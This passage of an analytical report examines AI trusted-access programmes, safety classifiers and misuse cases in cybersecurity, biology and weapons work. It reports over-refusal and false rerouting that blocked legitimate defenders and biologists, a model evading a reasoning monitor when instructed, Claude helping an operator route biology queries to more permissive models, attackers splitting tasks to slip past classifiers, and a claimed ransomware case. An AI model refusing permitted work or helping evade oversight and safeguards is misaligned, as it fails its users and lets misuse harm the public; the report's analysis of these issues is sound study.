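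But the software had flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so those 200 answers can't have been typical. The researchers and the software agreed on 80% of them, which implies that the software wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 answers it counted as refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If it made errors at the same rates in the full dataset, which had 291 flagged answers and 2,099 others, the true number of refusals would be

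291 × 0.65 + 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 294

The overall rate may therefore be about right, because the two kinds of error cancel out. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable.

The study tested the refusal training of models from 2024, so it can't show how often the classifiers of late 2026 block defenders. It also had no attackers for comparison. Attackers make the same claims about authorisation, so a model might be right to distrust those claims. Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, so it is unknown how much refusals hurt the students' defence.

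The study's researchers expect refusals to be more harmful when an agent does the work, because a person can reword a request, while an agent may fail without anyone noticing. An agent responding to a break-in might need to analyse the malware and then secure the system. In the study, models helped with these tasks 65.7% and 56.2% of the time. If refusals were independent, the agent would get help with both only 37% of the time.

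### Rerouting and the first complaints at OpenAI

OpenAI began using checks outside the conversation to verify users on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first it treated as having High cyber capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, because the user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

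Individuals could join Trusted Access by verifying their identity, and companies could request it for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. Members still weren't allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

For everyone else, classifiers monitored Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that an affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Restricting a whole account can stop an attacker who splits a task across several requests, but a false alarm about one project also leaves the user with a weaker model for all the others.

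At first, users didn't always know that this had happened, because OpenAI was still adding notices to its products. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and started behaving differently. The log for 12 February showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had come back despite verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a developer complained that OpenAI was taking the model away from existing users through "false triggers about cybersecurity".

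A bug may have caused some of these problems. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn says that a bug had led OpenAI to flag people wrongly, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. connorshinn was reporting this second-hand and didn't say how many people the bug affected. The February complaints are therefore good evidence that rerouting disrupted honest work, but they don't show how often the classifier made mistakes when it was working properly.

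Complaints continued after February. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counts at least ten reports of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July. They came from people administering systems, maintaining their own code and defending networks, and one said a false alarm had also blocked the verification process. These reports can't establish an error rate. Vaughan also claims that the classifier reacts to combinations of words rather than intent, but he doesn't test this.

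One bad edit to a prompted classifier can immediately disrupt a lot of legitimate work. The best-documented failure involved Guardian, which reviews a Codex agent's actions. OpenAI changed Guardian's prompt on 9 July, and according to Vaughan, Guardian then began treating ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old prompt four days later and called the problem "a prompting regression" in its release notes.

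OpenAI's API has different safeguards from Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold may temporarily lose access to the most cyber-capable models. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. If the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one employee's tests could interrupt everyone else's work.

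### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access as part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. The table shows which models, according to OpenAI, refused less in each tier in late November 2026.

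| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
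| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended work, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue access, though OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception.

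After approval, refusals decrease only once an administrator gives particular people or projects access to Daybreak. In the Codex app, users must also switch it on, because it is off by default. This limits the damage if an approved employee's agent goes wrong during ordinary programming. Companies must join a separate partner programme to use Daybreak in products for their own customers.

### Safeguards for a model at the Critical level

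On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser. OpenAI made this assessment itself, but it is consistent with AISI's later finding that Astra could take over the Zero Energy network.

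OpenAI responded partly by restricting access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations.

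The restrictions on Astra were an awkward reversal for OpenAI. In April, its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) had argued that restricting powerful models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers wouldn't wait. The restrictions are easier to reconcile with the same document's statement that more powerful capabilities should require stronger vetting. OpenAI said in September that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but nearly three months later, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only in organisations that also had Red approval.

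OpenAI also changed the model and the systems around it. It made refusals stricter for high-risk accounts and built on the probes it had introduced with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests in which half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. Astra refused a high share of the prompts overall, which is some evidence that it can resist new attacks. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so they measured only Astra's own refusals.

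OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another monitor, which checks every session in which Astra uses tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that might be unauthorised. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including long agent sessions with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

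The monitor mainly guards against the agent exceeding its instructions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. This weakens monitoring based on reasoning alone, though Astra violated security restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests.

### Anthropic's three tiers

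Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. It now has three, and each includes Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet. The table shows how Anthropic described the three levels in December.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
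| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has recently done testing for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

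Anthropic's programme requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the closest the programme comes to checking authorisation, but Anthropic relies on the applicant's word. A redacted contract or test report shows that a firm has had a client, but not that its future targets have agreed to be tested.

A tier also covers only work on an organisation's own systems, unless Anthropic separately approves the service that the organisation offers to customers. Penetration-testing firms therefore usually need both approvals. Under the managed service rules, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the results before the client sees them.

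All members must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived keys. Organisations with Red Team Access must also use company accounts and devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

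Members still face some blocks. In September, under the old system, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, said the approval covered only the uses described in the application. It listed ransomware and mass data theft among the activities that remained blocked. But in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a developer reports that Claude Code wrote ransomware after Anthropic had approved him for dual-use work. Nobody else has confirmed his account. If it is accurate, Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards further than it intended.

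### Why identity changes the calculation

The strongest argument for verification is that it lets a developer block fewer honest users without answering every anonymous request. In the earlier example, a developer should block a request if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 1%. Suppose that 3% of unverified users who ask for exploit code are malicious, compared with 0.1% of verified users (both figures are invented). The developer should then block the unverified users and help the verified ones, even when their requests are identical.

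Verification also discourages some attackers, because handing over a passport gives investigators a lead, even though it doesn't reveal their intent. But if attackers controlled 2% of the verified accounts asking for exploit code, that group would also be above the threshold. The benefit therefore depends on keeping attackers out both during and after approval.

Neither company solves the problem of scope this way. OpenAI says Trusted Access controls which models a customer can use, not which systems the customer's agents may attack. It recommends that customers check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope before the call runs, and stop the agent if the check isn't available. In the museum example, the tester's own software could hold a list of the ticket shop's servers and block the login to the payment company. The check would help an honest tester avoid a mistake, but an attacker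 would leave it out.

### Delays and excluded defenders

Two days is a reasonable wait for routine work, but a company that discovers an intruder on Friday night needs help analysing the malware immediately. Verification therefore mainly helps those who applied beforehand. Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days in an earlier version of its programme, while its help page from October gave a target of seven. Vaughan reports that some applicants to OpenAI's programme waited for weeks.

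Independent researchers can get help with defensive work, but neither company offers them a normal route to the tier for penetration testing. A freelance tester with a client's permission might therefore have less access than an employee of a large firm doing the same job. Anthropic also excludes smaller firms that are less than a year old and have no accreditation. These rules are easier to administer than judging each person's skill, but they favour established companies.

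Foreign defenders may have even fewer options. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. These restrictions reflect reasonable concerns about spying, but a hospital could lose access because of its government's behaviour, while criminals attacking it could use an open model.

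OpenAI's April plan proposed working with democratic allies and reaching small hospitals, schools and water companies through security firms and other intermediaries. Anthropic's managed service rules allow something similar. Using intermediaries could help organisations that lack the staff to run such models themselves, but they would still depend on a supplier that had passed the checks.

### Privacy, stolen accounts and insiders

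Security work often involves a client's secrets, so storing it with an AI company gives attackers another place to steal them from. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data and to allow human review of automated flags. It says only approved reviewers can read flagged content, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. That should deter casual snooping, but members still have to trust the company's controls.

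Organisations exempt from data retention can keep that exemption when they use the programme for internal work. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its paper *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems will search a customer's recent traffic for misuse and stolen credentials, then send any flags directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the material. This is better for privacy, and it works well when an outsider has stolen an account, because the customer has good reason to investigate. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, or if the employee who receives the flag is responsible for the misuse.

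A verified account is especially valuable to a thief because the safeguards block fewer of its requests. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Trusted Access members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Yubico, which sells such devices. A passkey makes a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic's limit on API keys addresses the theft of keys. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have stopped working sooner, unless the thief could also copy its replacement.

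Neither measure stops an insider who logs in normally. Background checks may catch someone with a criminal record, and limits on the number of users leave fewer people to monitor. But an approved tester who decides to rob a client can still use real credentials on a system they were recently authorised to test. The developer then has to spot the misuse from the agent's actions, such as copying far more data than a test requires. Neither company reports on its programme page how many approved accounts later turned out to belong to attackers, so outsiders can't tell how well the checks work.

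## Biological research that classifiers blocked and let through

Biology has no rule as simple as the one for penetration tests, which are legitimate if the network's owner has agreed to them. A virologist might study how a virus evades the immune system in order to design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and much of the work is the same either way. The biology part of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research of this kind.

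Anthropic says it doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. It believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

### The five cases

| Type of work | Claude model | What the classifier did | What raised concern |
|---|---|---|---|
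| Grant application for research on making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Not stated | Blocked every exchange | A military institute would do the work, and the request came through a platform that hid its users |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Confined the work to the weakest models, according to Anthropic | The virus could cause a pandemic, and the researcher hid their location and identity |
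| Grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Let it through | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and the laboratory had links to a state |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Not stated | Let most of it through | Some of the molecules could cause paralysis, and a state supported the research |
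| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Not stated | Let most of it through | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague |

### Why the classifier treated them differently

The chikungunya application proposed gain-of-function research, which changes an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The aim was to make the virus more harmful, so the classifier could detect the danger from the text.

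The orthopoxvirus application also dealt with immune evasion, but it aimed to show that removing a particular gene weakens the virus. Anthropic says the classifier let the request through because of this focus on weakening the virus. It adds that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That would save a scientist a lot of time. But Anthropic doesn't say whether experts thought the plan was good or anyone funded it, so the speed alone doesn't show that Claude helped the scientist do something they couldn't have done without it.

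The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, mainly to plan studies, analyse data and write up the work. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, and credits this to its classifiers, which block this research on stronger models. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked. The researcher may have preferred a cheaper one.

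The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts working on new molecules. A classifier broad enough to stop them would also stop a lot of drug research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

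### Evidence outside the request

The text of a request was often the least informative part of a case, but even a blocked request can give investigators a useful lead. The chikungunya application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Because of this discrepancy, Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange. The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

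However, each of the outside signals has innocent explanations. Military institutes develop vaccines to protect soldiers, and a scientist might keep a progress report vague to protect unpublished results.

Hiding one's identity is an especially weak sign of misuse among people in unsupported countries, because none of them can use Claude openly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists in such a country use Claude through resellers, and five of them work for a weapons programme. All 1,000 have to hide where they are, so concealment doesn't help Anthropic find the five.

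Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Warning signs are more useful in combination. For example, a plan to enhance a virus at a military laboratory, sent through a service that hides its users, is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish what the research is for.

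The scientists themselves may not know what their research is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal, so even a perfect test of sincerity would have cleared many of them.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to determine the users' intent. The cases therefore don't show what Anthropic would have done if the same scientists had worked in a supported country under their own names.

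The bans didn't end the chikungunya research. The platform's operator regained access within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, after the operator described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. A biology classifier would have been unlikely to flag a programming session. The classifier had blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms.

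Some press coverage was less careful than Anthropic about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, wrote of "potential plots" but said Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Others doubted the whole account, including a user on X, quoted by The National (2026), who complained that the media had repeated claims nobody could verify. That complaint is fair, since withholding the scientists' names protects them but also prevents outsiders from checking the cases.

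### A laboratory trial with novices

How much disruption from these safeguards is justified depends partly on how much a model helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

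Participants worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

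Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

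Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without them. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

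In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help and were unlikely to have made them several times more successful.

The novices struggled partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors the novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching.

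The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that participants couldn't study at home or ask an expert, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what models could do with scaffolding and laboratory automation.

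The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so the trial doesn't show how well they work. It also can't show how much the scientists in Anthropic's five cases gained. A model that barely helps a student could still save a virologist weeks, because an expert can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question.

### Newer evidence on agents

The trial's participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only in the last weeks. Models have since improved at designing molecules. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 candidate molecules to attach to a target protein, and Anthropic says half of them worked. The success rate in similar projects is usually 10–15%. With only 12 candidates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, which is still above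 the usual range. But the target may have been easy, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Since Opus was nearly as capable as the restricted Mythos 5.2 on this test, much of the protection against misuse depends on Opus's own classifiers.

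Agents can also search large amounts of biological data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from scientists. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) says that about 950 agents took part. But the work hasn't been peer-reviewed, nobody knows what the system does, and a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years. The work is reasonable evidence that agents can do a lot of analysis, but weaker evidence that they can make discoveries on their own.

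Human scientists still do all the physical work in Anthropic's laboratory. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, says in NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* that using AI to automate laboratory work is in its "very early innings". Agents have therefore improved most at design and analysis, while many of the trial's novices struggled with practical work. That could change. Deutscher reports that several organisations are already testing ways for Claude to control laboratory equipment.

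Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user with biology. None of this newer evidence measures what novices can do in a laboratory with 2026 models. Repeating the trial with agents instead of chatbots would be much more informative.

### Would trusted access solve the problem?

Anthropic concludes from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't "simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use fields. This is convincing because, if two scientists send the same words for different purposes, a classifier that has only those words as input must give both the same score, however well it is trained.

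Anthropic goes further, saying that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The five cases support this claim less well. An identity check would probably have stopped the reseller in the orthopoxvirus case. But several of the other users seem to have been real scientists backed by real institutions, and a check would have confirmed that without showing what the institutions planned to do with the results.

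In its final, more careful recommendation, Anthropic proposes combining classifiers for the most dangerous material with trusted access, and keeping users' data so that it can investigate misuse. This makes more sense than relying on identity checks alone, because an approved scientist could still misuse the model or pass access to someone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer such access, much as they do for security professionals. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology, so they can avoid Fable's limits. OpenAI limits its programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety, security and intended use of the model.

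Biologists' main objection is that the safeguards block ordinary work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash in June from researchers over Fable 5's broad safeguards. Anthropic admits it knew the safeguards would frustrate legitimate biology users. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that, in its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The improvement was mainly for questions about health and education. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Biologists might have noticed a much smaller improvement than 85%.

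Trusted access resolves this objection only for people who can get it. A scientist at a small company without an OpenAI service agreement can't join OpenAI's programme. Anthropic has a separate team plan that gives scientists subscriptions and credits. According to Anthropic, only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution can register for it and then add the rest of the laboratory. If developers used the same rule for access to advanced models, a junior researcher would need a senior colleague's approval. Civilian scientists in unsupported countries would have no legitimate way to get access, and Anthropic's search suggests that these scientists far outnumber the worrying cases.

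John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and a drug development programme, so it may be deciding whether potential rivals can use its best models. It told Reuters that it isn't competing with pharmaceutical and biotech companies, but an independent review of rejected applications would be more reassuring.

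Governments already judge risky research differently. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by whether it makes a biological agent more dangerous, so reviewers don't have to guess the scientist's intent. Lead scientists and their institutions must first identify such research, weigh its risks and benefits, and plan how to reduce the risks, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules, says a further expert review should normally take no more than 90 days.

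A classifier has to assess a request in seconds, usually with no information about the laboratory. Before reducing the safeguards for a project, developers could ask for proof that an institution has reviewed it. They would learn more from this than from a passport or a university email address, but it would add to the delays and wouldn't help scientists whose institutions have no such review. The US policy doesn't require AI companies to do anything like this. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy refers to the risks of AI but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

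## Missile, drone and procurement work done with coding agents

Weapons engineers and civilian robotics engineers write much of the same code. A drone has to estimate its position and hold its course in the wind whether it carries medicine or explosives. A classifier for weapons work therefore has a dual-use problem similar to that of a virology classifier, though the clues to misuse are different.

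Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved weapons software or design, one involved buying goods and one involved gathering intelligence. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece such programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources. A model's developer can see the work as engineers do it, but only the part they give to the model. Press coverage such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account without adding independent evidence.

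### A missile team made of Claude instances

Anthropic calls the group GTG-87001 and says it is in northern Yemen. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* says the details point to the Houthis, an Iran-aligned armed movement, but this is an inference, since Anthropic does not name them.

The cell worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers and ran several instances at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Many software companies organise agents this way, so the division of roles isn't a warning sign. But it may have spread the evidence over several traces, and the reviewing instance's trace may have contained only comments on control code.

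Much of the work was the kind a university team might do for a civilian survey drone. The agents adapted an open-source autopilot, tuned its controls, built firmware (the software that runs directly on a device's electronics) and simulated flights.

The vehicle's purpose was more revealing, because the rocket was supposed to home in on something at the end of its flight. A delivery drone may also steer itself towards a landing pad, but it slows down as it arrives. The range goal was another clue. Civilian rockets can travel much further than 2,000 km, but their engineers usually aim for a height or an orbit, whereas a missile's range is the distance to its target.

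The cell test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic says the test "appears to have failed" and that it has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Questions about a failed flight are weak evidence of weapons work on their own, since any rocketry club would ask them after a crash.

How much Claude helped is unclear. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise and hardware, so the agents probably saved them labour rather than teaching them a new field. Jacob Klein told Reuters that models wouldn't have been as good at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. The failed test doesn't clarify how much Claude helped, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the software or the hardware caused the failure.

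Banning the accounts took away the cell's agents but didn't end its programme. It had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

### Drone-swarm software on real electronics

The Russian drone project, GTG-27005, began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic believes a small team of freelancers, not a state body, ran it. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and other Russian state organisations, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

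The team set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could coordinate, choose targets and detonate without human approval. Claude Code wrote and tested the software and saved it directly in the team's project files. The team also went beyond writing code by loading firmware onto development boards and connecting small computers to a simulated environment. Anthropic reports no flight or attack.

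The table separates the ordinary engineering in the two cases from the details that pointed to a weapon. Those details come from Anthropic, while the civilian examples are only illustrations.

| Action | Civilian example | What pointed to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning flight controls | Keeping a survey drone steady in wind | The Yemeni rocket had to home in on a target |
| Simulating missions | Testing code without risking an aircraft | The Russian team repeatedly used a fixed strike location in Ukraine's Donetsk region |
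| Loading firmware onto boards | Making almost any electronic device | The wider system included a command to detonate |
| Training an image classifier | Finding lost hikers | The Russian team used combat footage and sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" |
| Coordinating several drones | Surveying a large farm | The drones could attack as well as observe and return |

Even some details in the last column need context. The Russian software had a target class for "person", but rescue drones and self-driving cars also have to recognise people. A rescue drone that detects someone reports their location and a car brakes, while this drone could detonate. A classifier can't distinguish these uses if its input includes the image training but not the code that acts on the result.

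Names and labels are also unreliable clues, because people can leave them out. The Yemeni cell hid both its goals and the products its software was for. It is harder to hide what the finished system does from a monitor that reads the whole project, but some civilian systems work the same way as weapons. A firefighting drone, for example, also releases its load over a chosen spot.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. That work was probably genuine, since the team took both civilian and military jobs, so a clean record is weak evidence about someone's next project.

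### Ordinary requests in a procurement record

The other Russian case, GTG-27006, involved hardly any engineering. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to help with ordinary purchasing tasks: finding suppliers, requesting quotations and drafting tender documents. The goods included magnetic sensors, solar cells for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrew. Agents with automated browsers collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender and merged the results into spreadsheets.

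Comparing what the manager told different people made the purpose clear. In emails to suppliers, the manager presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation and hid who would use the goods. Briefings written for the manager's director acknowledged that European controls blocked direct supply and described a route through another country as a way to evade them. For some orders, the user also cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers.

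A distributor may conceal a customer to stop the supplier from selling to that customer directly, and a company may ask about export controls because it wants to obey them. The contradiction between the emails and the briefings is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than either the secrecy or the questions about export controls.

Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane". This is true of the quotations, tenders and supplier searches, but less true of the briefings. A classifier trained to recognise sanctions evasion could have flagged a briefing without seeing the rest of the record. Anthropic doesn't say whether any classifier did.

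Hierarchical summaries could also expose the contradiction, but only if they recorded the stated buyer, the destination and the intended user.

Even the full record didn't show that every purchase was for a weapon. Anthropic couldn't connect all the customers to the Russian government or defence industry, and part of the work was a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. The company banned the account for breaking its rules on use and supported regions.

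### What the safeguards blocked and missed

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests, but not all. The cell got around them partly by splitting the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of requests it blocked or missed, or describe how the safeguards performed in the drone-swarm and procurement cases.

In a surveillance case from the same report, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing malware. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, as expected from the task-splitting experiments.

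Anthropic says it found the Yemeni cell and the drone team through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but it does not explain what prompted those investigations. If blocked requests prompted them, as in the chikungunya case, the classifiers were more useful than they appear when judging only by the requests they missed.

Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) says they "will be imperfect" because the engineering is dual use, but that it is better to start with something and improve it. That is reasonable, but neither this post nor the misuse report gives the classifiers' recall or false-positive rate. Anthropic did publish its nuclear classifier's results on artificial prompts.

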